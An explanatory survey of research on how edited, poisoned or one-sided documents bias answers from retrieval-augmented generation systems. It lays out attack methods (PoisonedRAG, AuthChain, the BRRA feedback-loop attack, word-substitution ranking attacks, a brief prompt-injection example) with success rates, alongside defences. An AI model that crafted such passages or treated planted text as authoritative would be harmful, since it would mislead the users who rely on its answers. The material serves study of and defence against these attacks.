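# How altered documents bias answers in retrieval-augmented generation

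## How retrieved text becomes an answer, and what counts as bias

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for material on a question and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020. Companies use it to let chatbots answer from internal files, and AI search services use it to answer from the web. RAG lets a model use private or recent information that its training data lacked, and readers can check the sources. Because the answer depends on the retrieved documents, someone who rewords a stored document or adds a few new ones can change the system's answers without modifying the model.

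The retriever searches the document collection, called the knowledge base, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer. For example, a shop might use such a system to answer customers' questions from its staff handbook. The handbook says "refunds are usually granted within 30 days", and a customer asks whether they will get a refund if they return an item after three weeks.

### From question to answer

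*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the standard procedure into an offline phase, which prepares the documents before anyone asks a question, and an online phase, which answers questions. In the offline phase, the system splits the handbook into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The model used in the experiments in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces 1,024 numbers per passage. The system stores each passage's embedding in a database.

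When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a list of the same length, and the retriever compares that list with every stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and higher means closer. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a refund passage at (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same question and a passage on staff parking at (4, −3) would score 0.

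The retriever ranks the passages by this score and passes on the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k. Yang and colleagues set k at five, as do Wu and Saxena (2025) in *Epistemic Bias Injection*. Wu and Saxena point out that retrieved pages can be long and that a larger k slows the model, brings in irrelevant text and may exceed the input limit. With k at five, the sixth-ranked passage has no influence on the answer, even if it scores almost as high as the fifth.

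Finally, the system puts the question and the chosen passages into one prompt, often with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and the generator writes the reply.

### What one changed word does

Now someone edits the handbook to read "refunds may be granted within 30 days". Before the edit, the assistant told the customer that a return after three weeks normally qualifies. Afterwards, it says that a refund is possible but not certain. The model, the question and the rest of the handbook are unchanged.

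The retriever barely responds to an edit like this, because embeddings can track wording more closely than meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working check that compares two versions of an instruction and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that broke the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83. Weakening "must" to "should", which is similar to the refund edit, was among the hardest changes to detect because it moved the embedding less than most faithful rewordings did. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an even closer example: two long sentences that differ only in having "may" or "may very well" score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. Frias's test sets were small, and the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups could separate reversals from paraphrases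 fairly well once the overlap in wording was equal. Some embeddings therefore contain the relevant information, but a plain similarity cut-off uses it poorly.

Those scores compare one version of a text with another, whereas a retriever compares each version with a question. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the retriever's comparison in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They had a language model rewrite the part of a document that supported a claim so that it supported the opposite, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, two embedding retrievers scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs; chance would give 50%. The two versions' scores typically differed by 0.01 or less. BM25, an older formula that ranks by shared keywords, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. If reversing a claim changes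 embedding scores so little, weakening "usually" to "may" should barely change the handbook passage's score.

Generators often repeat a false claim when the retrieved passages agree on it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one claim per question, rewrote the supplied passages containing it to match, and told three models to answer from those passages alone. In one case, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%, and one model reported 35%. Overall, the models gave only the altered claim in 47% to 51% of answers, and only the original, from memory, in about 3% or fewer. Most of the remaining answers were refusals or missed the altered point. A model will remember less of a private handbook than of a news story, so it would probably give the shop's customers the original facts from memory even less often.

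Models can also change how certain a statement sounds when they reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite sentences from science and radiology. The expressed certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs, depending on the model, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The models were rewriting text, not answering questions, but the same tendency could turn "may be granted" back into something close to a promise. Comparing one answer from before the edit with one from after it therefore gives only weak evidence of the edit's effect.

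### Three levers

The refund edit is a content edit, which changes what a passage means but leaves its ranking largely unchanged. Selvam and Ghosh's content edits include swapping names, dates and numbers, reversing relations, changing causes, and altering negation or modality (words such as "may" and "must").

A ranking edit makes the retriever more likely to find a passage without changing the passage's message. Suppose the shop's knowledge base also holds an old memo advising staff to refuse opened goods. It ranks ninth for the customer's question, partly because it uses "reimbursement" where customers write "money back". Someone replaces a few such words, and the memo rises to third, high enough to reach the generator with its advice unchanged. Many attacks that researchers describe as small wording changes are ranking edits.

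The idea of attacking by word substitution predates its use against RAG. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defines an attack that replaces up to a fixed fraction of a document's words, each with a listed synonym, to raise the document in search results. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied word substitution to RAG in *The Silent Saboteur*. Their method swaps words step by step to move a document into the top three results from a collection of more than 8.8 million, and changes 3% to 5% of the document's words on average. *RefineRAG* (2026) also adapts word-level substitution, long a standard way to fool text classifiers, to raise retrieval similarity.

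In practice, content edits and ranking edits are hard to separate. Song and colleagues report that most edited documents stayed more than 99% similar to their originals, but given Frias's audit, a high similarity score alone cannot show that the meaning survived. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond changing single words. It uses a language model to rewrite sentences and insert short phrases, making a document relevant to a whole set of questions while keeping the stance the attacker wants.

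One-sided additions leave existing documents unchanged. Someone who can write to the knowledge base, or to a website that feeds it, adds accurate passages that all favour one side. For the shop, these might be several true accounts of refunds that staff refused. Because k is fixed, each account that enters the top five pushes another passage out, so the generator receives a true but lopsided sample. Yang and colleagues stress that such an attacker need not invent anything, and that checking claims one at a time will not reveal the bias, because it comes from the mix of passages. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments on ranking, where a larger share of one opinion among the top three passages led the model to change the opinion in its answer. Attackers can also combine these methods, and to some extent they must, because an accurate new passage has no effect until it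 ranks high enough to reach the generator.

Content edits, ranking edits and one-sided additions change the evidence but contain no instructions. They differ from prompt injection, in which a document carries instructions to the model, such as a hidden line telling the assistant to refuse every refund. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Song and colleagues compared prompt injection with word substitution. On contested questions, their strongest injection method succeeded 98% of the time, against 47% for word substitution. On factual questions, the rates were 42% and 45%. The injected documents were also much easier to notice. For contested questions, human judges rated their naturalness at 1.2 on average on a five-point scale, against 4.2 for the word-substituted documents. A filter that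 searches for commands could catch injected documents, but it would miss a weakened refund clause because the clause contains no command.

### Bias as a shift

Bias, for the purpose of comparing these attacks, is a shift in the content or stance of an answer relative to the same system before the documents changed. Write D for the knowledge base before the change and D′ for the one after it:

bias = s(answer from D′) − s(answer from D)

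The function s scores an answer on a fixed scale, such as −1 for against, 0 for neutral and +1 for in favour. Wu and Saxena define bias in this form, using as s a polarization score that they compute from embeddings.

Defining bias as a shift in the answer doesn't require agreement on what a neutral answer would look like. People who disagree about whether shops should have to refund unwanted goods, and therefore about what a balanced answer to that question contains, can still agree that the assistant's answer moved and in which direction. Wu and Saxena likewise count a shift as bias whether it leads towards or away from any particular position.

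This definition leaves open whether the first answer was fair. If the original documents strongly supported one side, a correction towards the middle also counts as bias. A shift also doesn't prove wrongdoing. If the shop did tighten its policy, the new answer is right and an unchanged answer would be wrong. The threat Wu and Saxena describe is a shift that an outsider causes covertly and without authority, and comparing two answers cannot show that a shift was caused this way.

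Comparing answers before and after a change is an established software testing method called metamorphic testing. The tester states in advance how the output should respond to a given change, then checks pairs of outputs. Kim and colleagues applied this to RAG systems, expecting the answer to stay the same when irrelevant text was added and to change when a relevant fact was updated. Measured against known correct answers, these checks reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, where F1 combines missed faults and false alarms and 1 is perfect. The best metric from RAGAS, a common toolkit that scores answers one at a time, reached 0.57. According to Yang and colleagues, single-answer scores would miss slanted evidence in particular because an answer that accurately restates one-sided passages scores well on faithfulness.

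A raw difference also contains noise because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Gong and colleagues scored answers from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting) and measured the absolute change, which random variation can only inflate. With one generator, the average change under attack was 0.49. Subtracting the change that occurs with clean documents left 0.26, so nearly half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation.

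### Counting successes

The question "How long do customers have to return goods?" has a correct answer, which is the shop's actual policy, and an attack has done damage if the assistant departs from it. "Should the law require shops to give refunds?" has no correct answer, so an evaluator can instead record a text's stance, which is for, against or neutral.

The most common measure in this research is the attack success rate:

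attack success rate = targeted questions whose answer changed as the attacker wanted / all targeted questions

Song and colleagues measure the attack success rate on both kinds of question but define success differently for each. On factual questions, the edited document must cause the system to give a wrong answer; on contested ones, it must change the system's stance. They also report retrieval and generation separately. On factual questions, with one of their generators, the edited document reached the top three results in 65% of cases and changed the answer in 69% of those, for an overall success rate of 45%. On contested questions, it reached the top three more often (79%) but then changed the answer less often (59%), for an overall rate of 47%. Similar overall rates can therefore reflect different weaknesses in the retriever and the generator. Song and colleagues suggest that contested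 topics give an attacker more documents to promote, but also give the generator more opposing views to weigh against them.

Yang and colleagues object to using the attack success rate on contested questions because it assumes a definite wrong answer. A single supportive reply to such a question is not a fault, but leaning the same way across many of them is, so they average the stance labels over a whole set of questions into a stance score. The success rate also ignores how far an answer moves. If only changed stances are counted, a shift from opposed to neutral counts as much as one from opposed to fully in favour.

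## Why retrieval gives outsiders more ways in

To change what a language model answers from memory, an outsider has to get material into its training data before training ends. Retrieval adds a second body of text, which the operator keeps updating while people use the system. Each stage between a source document and the answer gives an outsider another chance to change the answer.

### What the store takes in

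The shop's handbook has perhaps three editors, but many knowledge bases also hold wiki pages, forum posts, customer uploads and crawled websites written by people the operator doesn't know. Wu and Saxena note that operators often fill knowledge bases from loosely controlled web sources. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to get text in. An attacker could edit Wikipedia pages, or could post fake news and host malicious websites, as people have already done to attack public AI search. An insider could add text to a company's private store. Citing earlier research, the paper gives a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

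The software that loads the documents can also have weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four flaws in an open-source RAG chatbot, with possible effects including poisoned output and inaccurate document loading.

Next, the system splits documents into passages, which can separate a claim from the words that limit it. Suppose the handbook says "Staff may refuse refunds on opened goods" and continues "This applies only to software". If the two sentences end up in different passages, the system may tell a customer with an opened kettle only that staff can refuse a refund. Splitting can also separate a memo from its heading, "Draft, not in force". These errors can happen without an attacker, but splitting probably helps attackers, because they can write a passage that is complete in itself while the genuine evidence is spread across several.

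*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much completeness matters. The researchers took 323 genuine documents that supported correct answers and restructured them so that each covered every element of the question and the links between them. When half of the documents supplied to the model supported a wrong answer, the restructuring raised average accuracy across three GPT models from 80% to 88%. An attacker can structure a false passage in the same way.

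### Winning a place in the top five

The ranking formula measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether it is true. The attacker also has to win only the top k places, and a bigger collection makes this harder only if it contains more passages close to that question.

PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, is the starting point for most later work. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must rank the poisoned text in the top k, and the text must lead the generator to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues write a separate part of the text for each condition. In the simpler version, the attacker can neither see nor query the retriever or the generator. The retrieval part therefore repeats the target question, since nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. A language model writes the other part, a short false account. Passages that open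 by repeating a likely user question are therefore worth a defender's attention.

The tests used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, with collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts for each question, and the retriever passed five texts to the model. The attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight language models. With PaLM 2, their default model, the rates for the three datasets were 97%, 99% and 91%. Both conditions mattered. Texts containing only the question filled almost all of the top five places but succeeded on at most 6% of questions. The false account without the question succeeded on 69% of questions in the smallest collection and 57% in the largest. In the middle collection, it ranked high enough without the question to succeed every time.

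These figures show how easily an attacker can get poisoned texts retrieved, but they show much less about how a model weighs false evidence against true. In the smallest collection, poisoned texts made up 96% of the retrieved texts, so the generator usually received almost nothing else. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Chang and colleagues gave the attacker only one document per question, so it had to compete with up to four others. This reduced PoisonedRAG's average success rate to between 45% and 60%, depending on the dataset. Their own attack, AuthChain, averaged 87.0%, 81.5% and 77.8% across six models on the three datasets. An AuthChain document addresses the question's intent, covers all its elements in one connected account, and adds signs of authority such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. It ranked in the top five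 for 91% to 98% of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

### What the generator does with it

The generator tends to follow the passages it receives, as Selvam and Ghosh's tests with altered news stories showed. Chang and colleagues measured how much signs of authority strengthen this tendency. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly from memory, and gave three GPT models documents with the correct answer alongside documents with a wrong one. When half of the documents were correct, plain false documents misled the models 32% of the time on average, and versions with signs of authority did so 61% of the time. When three quarters were correct, the rates were 9% and 45%. Adding correct documents therefore protected against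 plain false documents much better than against those with signs of authority.

Defences in the generator reduced AuthChain's success without stopping it. InstructRAG, which chooses answers by the supporting reasons in the retrieved passages, cut the average success rate across all models and datasets from 82% to 42%. AstuteRAG, which also checks the passages against the model's own knowledge, cut it to 33%. With GPT-3.5, AuthChain succeeded 54% to 61% of the time after three rounds of related dialogue, down from 74% to 90% when the same questions were asked alone. Chang and colleagues tested factual questions and mainly public knowledge bases, so their rates may not apply to open-ended questions or a tightly controlled company knowledge base.

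Different evidence doesn't always produce a different answer. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has a language model write an imagined fact-check of a claim, then searches for evidence resembling it. They told the model to write versions that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. About half of the retrieved evidence differed between these versions, but the final verdicts stayed largely stable. They slanted only the search and planted no false documents in the collection.

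A poisoned document takes effect once the system has indexed it, without any retraining. Until someone removes it, it can reach every user whose question retrieves it. Invicti, a security company, similarly says that a stored prompt injection affects every later interaction that reads from the store, even in other sessions.

### Does machine-written text rank higher?

PoisonedRAG and AuthChain both use language models to write their passages. This would further help attackers if retrievers ranked machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. Researchers reported such a preference in 2024 and called it source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) links it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which is usually low for machine-written text.

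Newer tests support the narrower claim that some training can make retrievers favour machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages labelled as relevant. The tests mixed human-written and machine-written versions of the same scientific abstracts. Before this training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a relevant human-written text first for 28% of queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 23%. Afterwards, the figures were 24% and 31%. Other retrievers without this training favoured human-written text on one dataset and machine-written text on another.

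Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although some differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, which a company is probably more likely to install, gave mixed results. One favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, and another favoured human text on 12. An operator would therefore have to test its own retriever for this preference.

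The cause of this bias is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled as relevant tend to be more predictable and use slightly rarer words than other passages, and that machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever can learn to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance. However, predictability correlated only weakly with ranking scores (about −0.02 to −0.03), and in Xion and Nejdl's test, perplexity predicted relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias both by balancing the training examples and by removing the bias-related component from the embeddings.

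Machine-written text can also crowd out other sources through volume and careful targeting. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added up to 20 machine-written articles that combined those pages and used their distinctive keywords. When these articles made up half of the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten places under keyword search and 76% when a language model ranked the pages. When they made up two thirds, they filled about 80% under both methods. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% throughout, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

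### When answers go back into the store

If the shop saves its assistant's replies as new help articles, a slanted reply becomes a source for later replies. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Biased Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA), which is built around this loop.

The attacker first generates documents about a social group, keeping those that score well for credibility, apparent authority and the ability to draw a biased answer from a model. The authority can come from invented studies. The attacker then changes the stored embedding of each document to bring it closer to the target question:

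h′ = h + λ · ((h · q) / ‖q‖²) · q

Here h is the document's embedding, q is the question's, and λ sets the size of the change. The added term is the part of h that points in the direction of q. For example, a question at (3, 4) and a document at (5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.60. Setting λ to 1 moves the document to (6.8, 2.4) and raises the similarity to 0.83 without changing the text.

The attacker also places the poisoned documents first in the index, so that retrieval favors them when scores are nearly tied, and writes a prompt that encourages the model to treat them as fact. When an answer shows the intended bias, the attacker adds it to the store as a new document. The more biased the answer, the more weight its document gets in later searches.

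Wang and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions from two standard bias tests. The table shows the percentage of stereotyped choices before and after the attack. Positive questions are about a favourable trait, such as being good at maths, and negative questions are about an unfavourable one.

| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
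| Age | 20 → 70 | 10 → 60 | 5 → 50 | 20 → 90 |
| Race | 35 → 50 | 35 → 50 | 25 → 50 | 30 → 55 |
| Gender, positive | 33 → 80 | 13 → 60 | 5 → 53 | 13 → 80 |
| Gender, negative | 33 → 80 | 33 → 67 | 50 → 60 | 40 → 60 |
| Disability, positive | 33 → 60 | 13 → 40 | 7 → 60 | 27 → 60 |
| Disability, negative | 47 → 67 | 13 → 60 | 53 → 73 | 40 → 67 |

Stereotyped choices rose in every case, most steeply for age. The individual numbers are unreliable, though, because most are multiples of one fifteenth or one twentieth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 or 20 questions. The tenfold rise for Qwen-2.5-32B on age would then be a change from one stereotyped answer in 20 to ten in 20.

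The attack also requires a lot of access. Wang and colleagues say that the attacker has no access to the language model's internals but can rewrite stored embeddings, reorder the index and shape the prompt. Few outsiders could do all that, and someone who controls the prompt could bias the answers more directly. Part of the effect needs much less access. In a comparison using GPT-4o-mini and gender questions, an attack that only added misleading documents raised stereotyped choices from 33% to 57% on positive questions and to 50% on negative ones, while BRRA reached 80% on both. Changing the embeddings may not have been necessary to get the documents retrieved, because BM25, which doesn't use embeddings, also retrieved poisoned documents for every question.

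Wang and colleagues did not run the attack with the loop switched off, so their results can't show how much the loop contributes. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work at the marketing firm Graphite, studied a similar loop without an attacker. They had a model answer a question from web pages, turned its answer into an article, added the article to the sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Adding a single article based on the model's own answer could start this, and it didn't happen when they added none. It generally happened faster with larger passages.

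This makes the feedback in BRRA plausible, but answers can lose variety without shifting towards an attacker's chosen side. When Druck and Smith repeated one question about the best video streamers, different names remained in each run. An early planted article might therefore influence which names remain, though they did not test this. They also added no new human-written pages during the simulations, which probably made collapse more likely than it would be on the open web.

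Wang and colleagues tested a defence that searches with several slightly altered versions of each question and adds fairness instructions to the prompt. With it, stereotyped choices on gender questions ranged from 0% to 67%, compared with 53% to 80% under attack without it. For Qwen-2.5-32B on negative questions, the rate was higher with the defence (67%) than without it (60%). Other researchers have since used the defence as a baseline against one-sided passages.

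### Controls at each stage

The earliest defence is to approve sources before they enter the store. Chang and colleagues recommend checking new text against trusted sources, examining the evidence behind official-sounding claims, and watching for repeated phrases that invoke authority or clusters of new documents that support one story. They did not measure how well these measures work. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a prioritised list of controls against data poisoning, prompt injection and manipulated queries.

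Automatic filters would take less work than human approval, and Yu and colleagues suggest flagging fluent text that cites few sources. Filters that rely on perplexity alone look weak. Zou and colleagues found them insufficient against PoisonedRAG, and AuthChain's documents are more natural, with an average perplexity of 33 compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG's.

Edit histories help editors catch changes to existing documents. An editor who can see that someone replaced "are usually" with "may be" in the refund clause can ask why and restore the old text. The history should show the changed words, because a similarity score can miss a change in meaning, as Frias's audit showed. Edit histories do little against PoisonedRAG or AuthChain, which add new documents that have no earlier version to compare.

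Operators can set access rights separately for each part of the system. A shop employee who edits the handbook doesn't need to change stored embeddings, the index or the prompt. Withholding those rights would block much of BRRA, but it wouldn't stop someone who is allowed to add documents.

Combining keyword and embedding search forces a poisoned passage to score well on both, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Abrishamchian and colleagues' tests, keyword search scored an original passage above its reversed version far more often than embedding search did. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword methods vary in whether they favour human or machine text. However, a PoisonedRAG passage contains all the question's keywords because it repeats the question, and both keyword search and embedding search retrieved BRRA's documents. Wang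 and colleagues tested the two kinds of search only separately.

Reranking has the clearest measured effect. A reranker is a second model that reads the candidate passages and reorders them before they reach the generator. In a second test, Yu and colleagues used machine-written articles in which they had replaced correct facts with plausible errors. Under keyword search, these articles took 24% of the top ten places when they made up half of the pool and 19% when they made up two thirds. With a language model as the ranker, they took less than 0.1%. The same ranker had let well-written, mostly accurate machine-written articles fill about 80% of the places, so it filtered out poor content but did not preserve a variety of sources. Yu and colleagues add that running a language model on every search is often too expensive for large systems. They also did not test texts tailored to each question,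 like those AuthChain uses.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers these problems in its 2026 Top 10 for language-model applications. According to SC Media, prompt injection remains first, and the list also includes data and model poisoning, misinformation, and vector and embedding weaknesses. Meiri (2026) reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that the new order reflects real incidents and how companies now deploy these systems. The vector and embedding entry is the closest to retrieval. Explaining the 2025 version of that entry, SC Media says that malicious insiders and unverified external sources can poison data, and warns that stores shared by several users or applications can supply contradictory data. A weakened refund clause fits the poisoning and embedding entries better because it is not a prompt injection.

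### Where retrieval helps the defender

An operator can choose which documents go into the store. If the shop's assistant reads only a handbook that three people can edit, an outsider has to deceive one of them or break into the system. But a small curated store covers fewer questions, and it still depends on its editors.

Citations let readers check an answer's sources. Druck and Smith point out that a RAG system can cite what it retrieved, whereas a model answering from memory can't attribute its answer to a particular training document. In Yu and colleagues' test with misleading articles, at most 0.5% of the answers' citations went to those articles, even when the articles made up about a fifth of the search results. Citations help less when the source looks trustworthy. A reader who follows a link to an AuthChain document will find an official-sounding endorsement and would have to check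 that too.

Operators can also delete a bad document, and the retriever will stop finding it once the index is updated. Removing a document's influence from a trained model is much harder, because deleting the file doesn't change the model's parameters. If the system saves its answers, though, the false claim may survive in articles based on the deleted document, so the operator has to find and remove those too.

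## Changing a fact, a number or a qualifier in a source passage

Selvam and Ghosh edited a source passage to change a 48% rise in women's basketball attendance to 35%. The GPT model that repeated the false figure also gave the season's total attendance, 2,353,735, and added that this was the highest in 22 seasons. Both details were correct because the edit changed nothing else in the passage. A reader who checked them might have trusted the false figure more.

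A content edit barely affects a passage's ranking, so an attacker can choose one that the retriever already ranks highly. The edited passage also usually keeps its source. But the attacker needs a way to alter the document or replace it with an edited copy.

### Kinds of edit

Selvam and Ghosh used language models to select which claim to alter for each of their 300 questions. The table shows how often each type of edit occurred. The examples of number and relation edits come from their paper, and the others use the shop's handbook.

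| Edit | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 103 | "Ask the store manager" → "Ask the manufacturer" |
| Number | 64 | Attendance rose 48% → 35% |
| Cause | 46 | "Most returns result from faulty parts" → "from misuse" |
| Date | 32 | "Applies from 1 March" → "from 1 June" |
| Relation | 23 | A jury found for the defendant → for the plaintiff |
| Negation or modality | 15 | "Refunds are usually granted" → "may be granted" |
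| Location | 12 | "Return goods to any branch" → "to the warehouse" |
| Ranking | 4 | "Kettles are our most returned product" → "second most returned" |
| Affiliation | 1 | "The repairer works for the shop" → "for the manufacturer" |

Some edits need more rewriting than others. Changing 48% to 35% required replacing only one figure, but reversing the jury's verdict also required changing the company's win to a loss and its rising share price to a falling one, so that the passage would not contradict itself.

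The same claim may also appear in several passages. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote every supplied passage that contained it. This took about three passages per question on average and 14 at most, though 108 questions needed only one. About half of the answers gave only the altered claim, but that result applies when an attacker can change all the relevant evidence. An attacker who can edit only one document will often leave the original claim in other passages, so the model receives contradictory evidence.

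The models differed in how they responded when they didn't repeat the altered claim. Grok 4.3 refused or called the evidence insufficient in 25% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18% and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Only 1% to 4% of answers pointed out an inconsistency, which is unsurprising because the researchers had carefully removed inconsistencies. Some of the refusals might have happened with the original passages too.

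Software can also choose the replacement words. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used small language models to search for substitute names and similar details that made the correct answer less likely. These substitutions cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 questions from 82% to between 45% and 68%, depending on which small model ran the search.

An operator who keeps an untouched copy of each document can catch many of these errors. Selvam and Ghosh had the same three models check each answer against the original passages, without telling them what had changed. The models flagged 85% of the answers that repeated the altered claim and 67% of those that gave both versions. For the errors they flagged, they cited one of the altered passages as the source at least 94% of the time, which would show an editor where to look. The check needs the untouched copy because an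 answer that repeats the altered figure of 35% agrees with the edited passage.

### Which edits do the most damage

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared different kinds of corruption under the same conditions. They started with 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that states the correct answer. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

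- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. A subtle version uses the wrong option that is easiest to confuse with the right one, and an obvious version uses a clearly worse option.
- Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that a different answer is correct. Subtle versions hedge the statement, and obvious ones make it boldly.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps digits in the correct answer. Severity sets the size of the error.
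- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences and leaves the answer intact. Severity sets how far they stray from the subject.

All the versions, about 183,000 documents, were in a single index. For each test, a filter limited the search to one kind and one level of corruption, which kept the retriever from finding an uncorrupted copy of the article. The embedding model, the retriever and the prompt stayed the same, and k was always five, so differences in accuracy came from the documents and from how each model handled them.

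Five models answered 700 questions in each condition. The table shows the percentage they answered correctly, with results for corrupted documents in the order subtle / moderate / obvious. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | No documents | Sound documents | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 99 | 51 / 53 / 52 | 56 / 41 / 56 | 91 / 92 / 93 | 98 / 98 / 98 |
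| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 75 / 73 / 76 | 89 / 88 / 90 | 97 / 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 100 | 51 / 50 / 50 | 67 / 60 / 68 | 96 / 96 / 94 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 100 | 31 / 30 / 29 | 45 / 36 / 46 | 93 / 94 / 91 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 99 | 28 / 25 / 28 | 38 / 23 / 34 | 88 / 89 / 89 | 96 / 97 / 89 |

Every model scored close to 100% with accurate documents, but scored lower with factually corrupted documents than with none. A higher score without documents did not reliably protect a model from this corruption. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but with factually corrupted documents it scored about 30% and Opus about 75%. The two models apparently differ in how readily they abandon an answer they would otherwise get right when a document contradicts it.

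Subtle factual edits lowered accuracy about as much as obvious ones. No model's accuracy varied by more than about three points between levels of subtlety, which is within the margin of error. This favours the attacker, because an editor is less likely to notice a plausible error than a glaring one.

Four of the five models scored lowest on moderate contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% at that level and 56% at each of the others. Yang, Ma and Du warn that the language model set the levels and no human readers confirmed them, so the dip may partly reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the moderate versions.

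The experiment's design probably explains much of why numeric typos had a small effect. The article still gives the letter of the correct option, so a model can choose the right letter even when the number beside it is wrong. Articles whose answers contain no number also have little for a numeric typo to corrupt. An assistant that has to write out the number can't rely on a letter, as the attendance example shows.

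Yang, Ma and Du also removed the filter, so that the retriever could draw on all thirteen versions of each article. Corrupted versions then made up about 79% of the documents it retrieved, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 95%. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because only three of the twelve corrupted versions, those with factual corruption, omit the correct answer. The three contradictory versions contain it alongside a wrong one, and the other six still point to it.

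The absolute figures would probably differ for ordinary documents, because each article here states outright which option is correct, while a handbook or news story leaves more to interpretation. The comparison between kinds of corruption is more useful. Changing the claim a question depends on did far more harm than adding clutter around it.

### When a sound version is also there

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an edited copy competes with the original. The study used 144 questions whose answers change over time and gave each model a fixed set of documents that always included the correct ones, along with others that could mislead it.

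Some of the misleading documents were real pages that were out of date or answered a slightly different question. To imitate deliberate misinformation, the researchers also had a language model make minimally edited copies of the correct documents, swapping names and similar details, and they put new dates on outdated pages. One edited copy credits a record number of award wins to the wrong person. The edited and re-dated documents had invented, suspicious-looking web addresses, which the models could see in one test but not in another. The number and length of the misleading documents stayed roughly the same throughout.

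| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 71% | 70% | 64% |
| With outdated pages | 65% | 64% | 57% |
| With outdated pages and pages on slightly different questions | 56% | 62% | 51% |
| With edited and re-dated documents as well, addresses shown | 43% | 43% | 35% |
| The same, addresses hidden | 34% | 35% | 29% |

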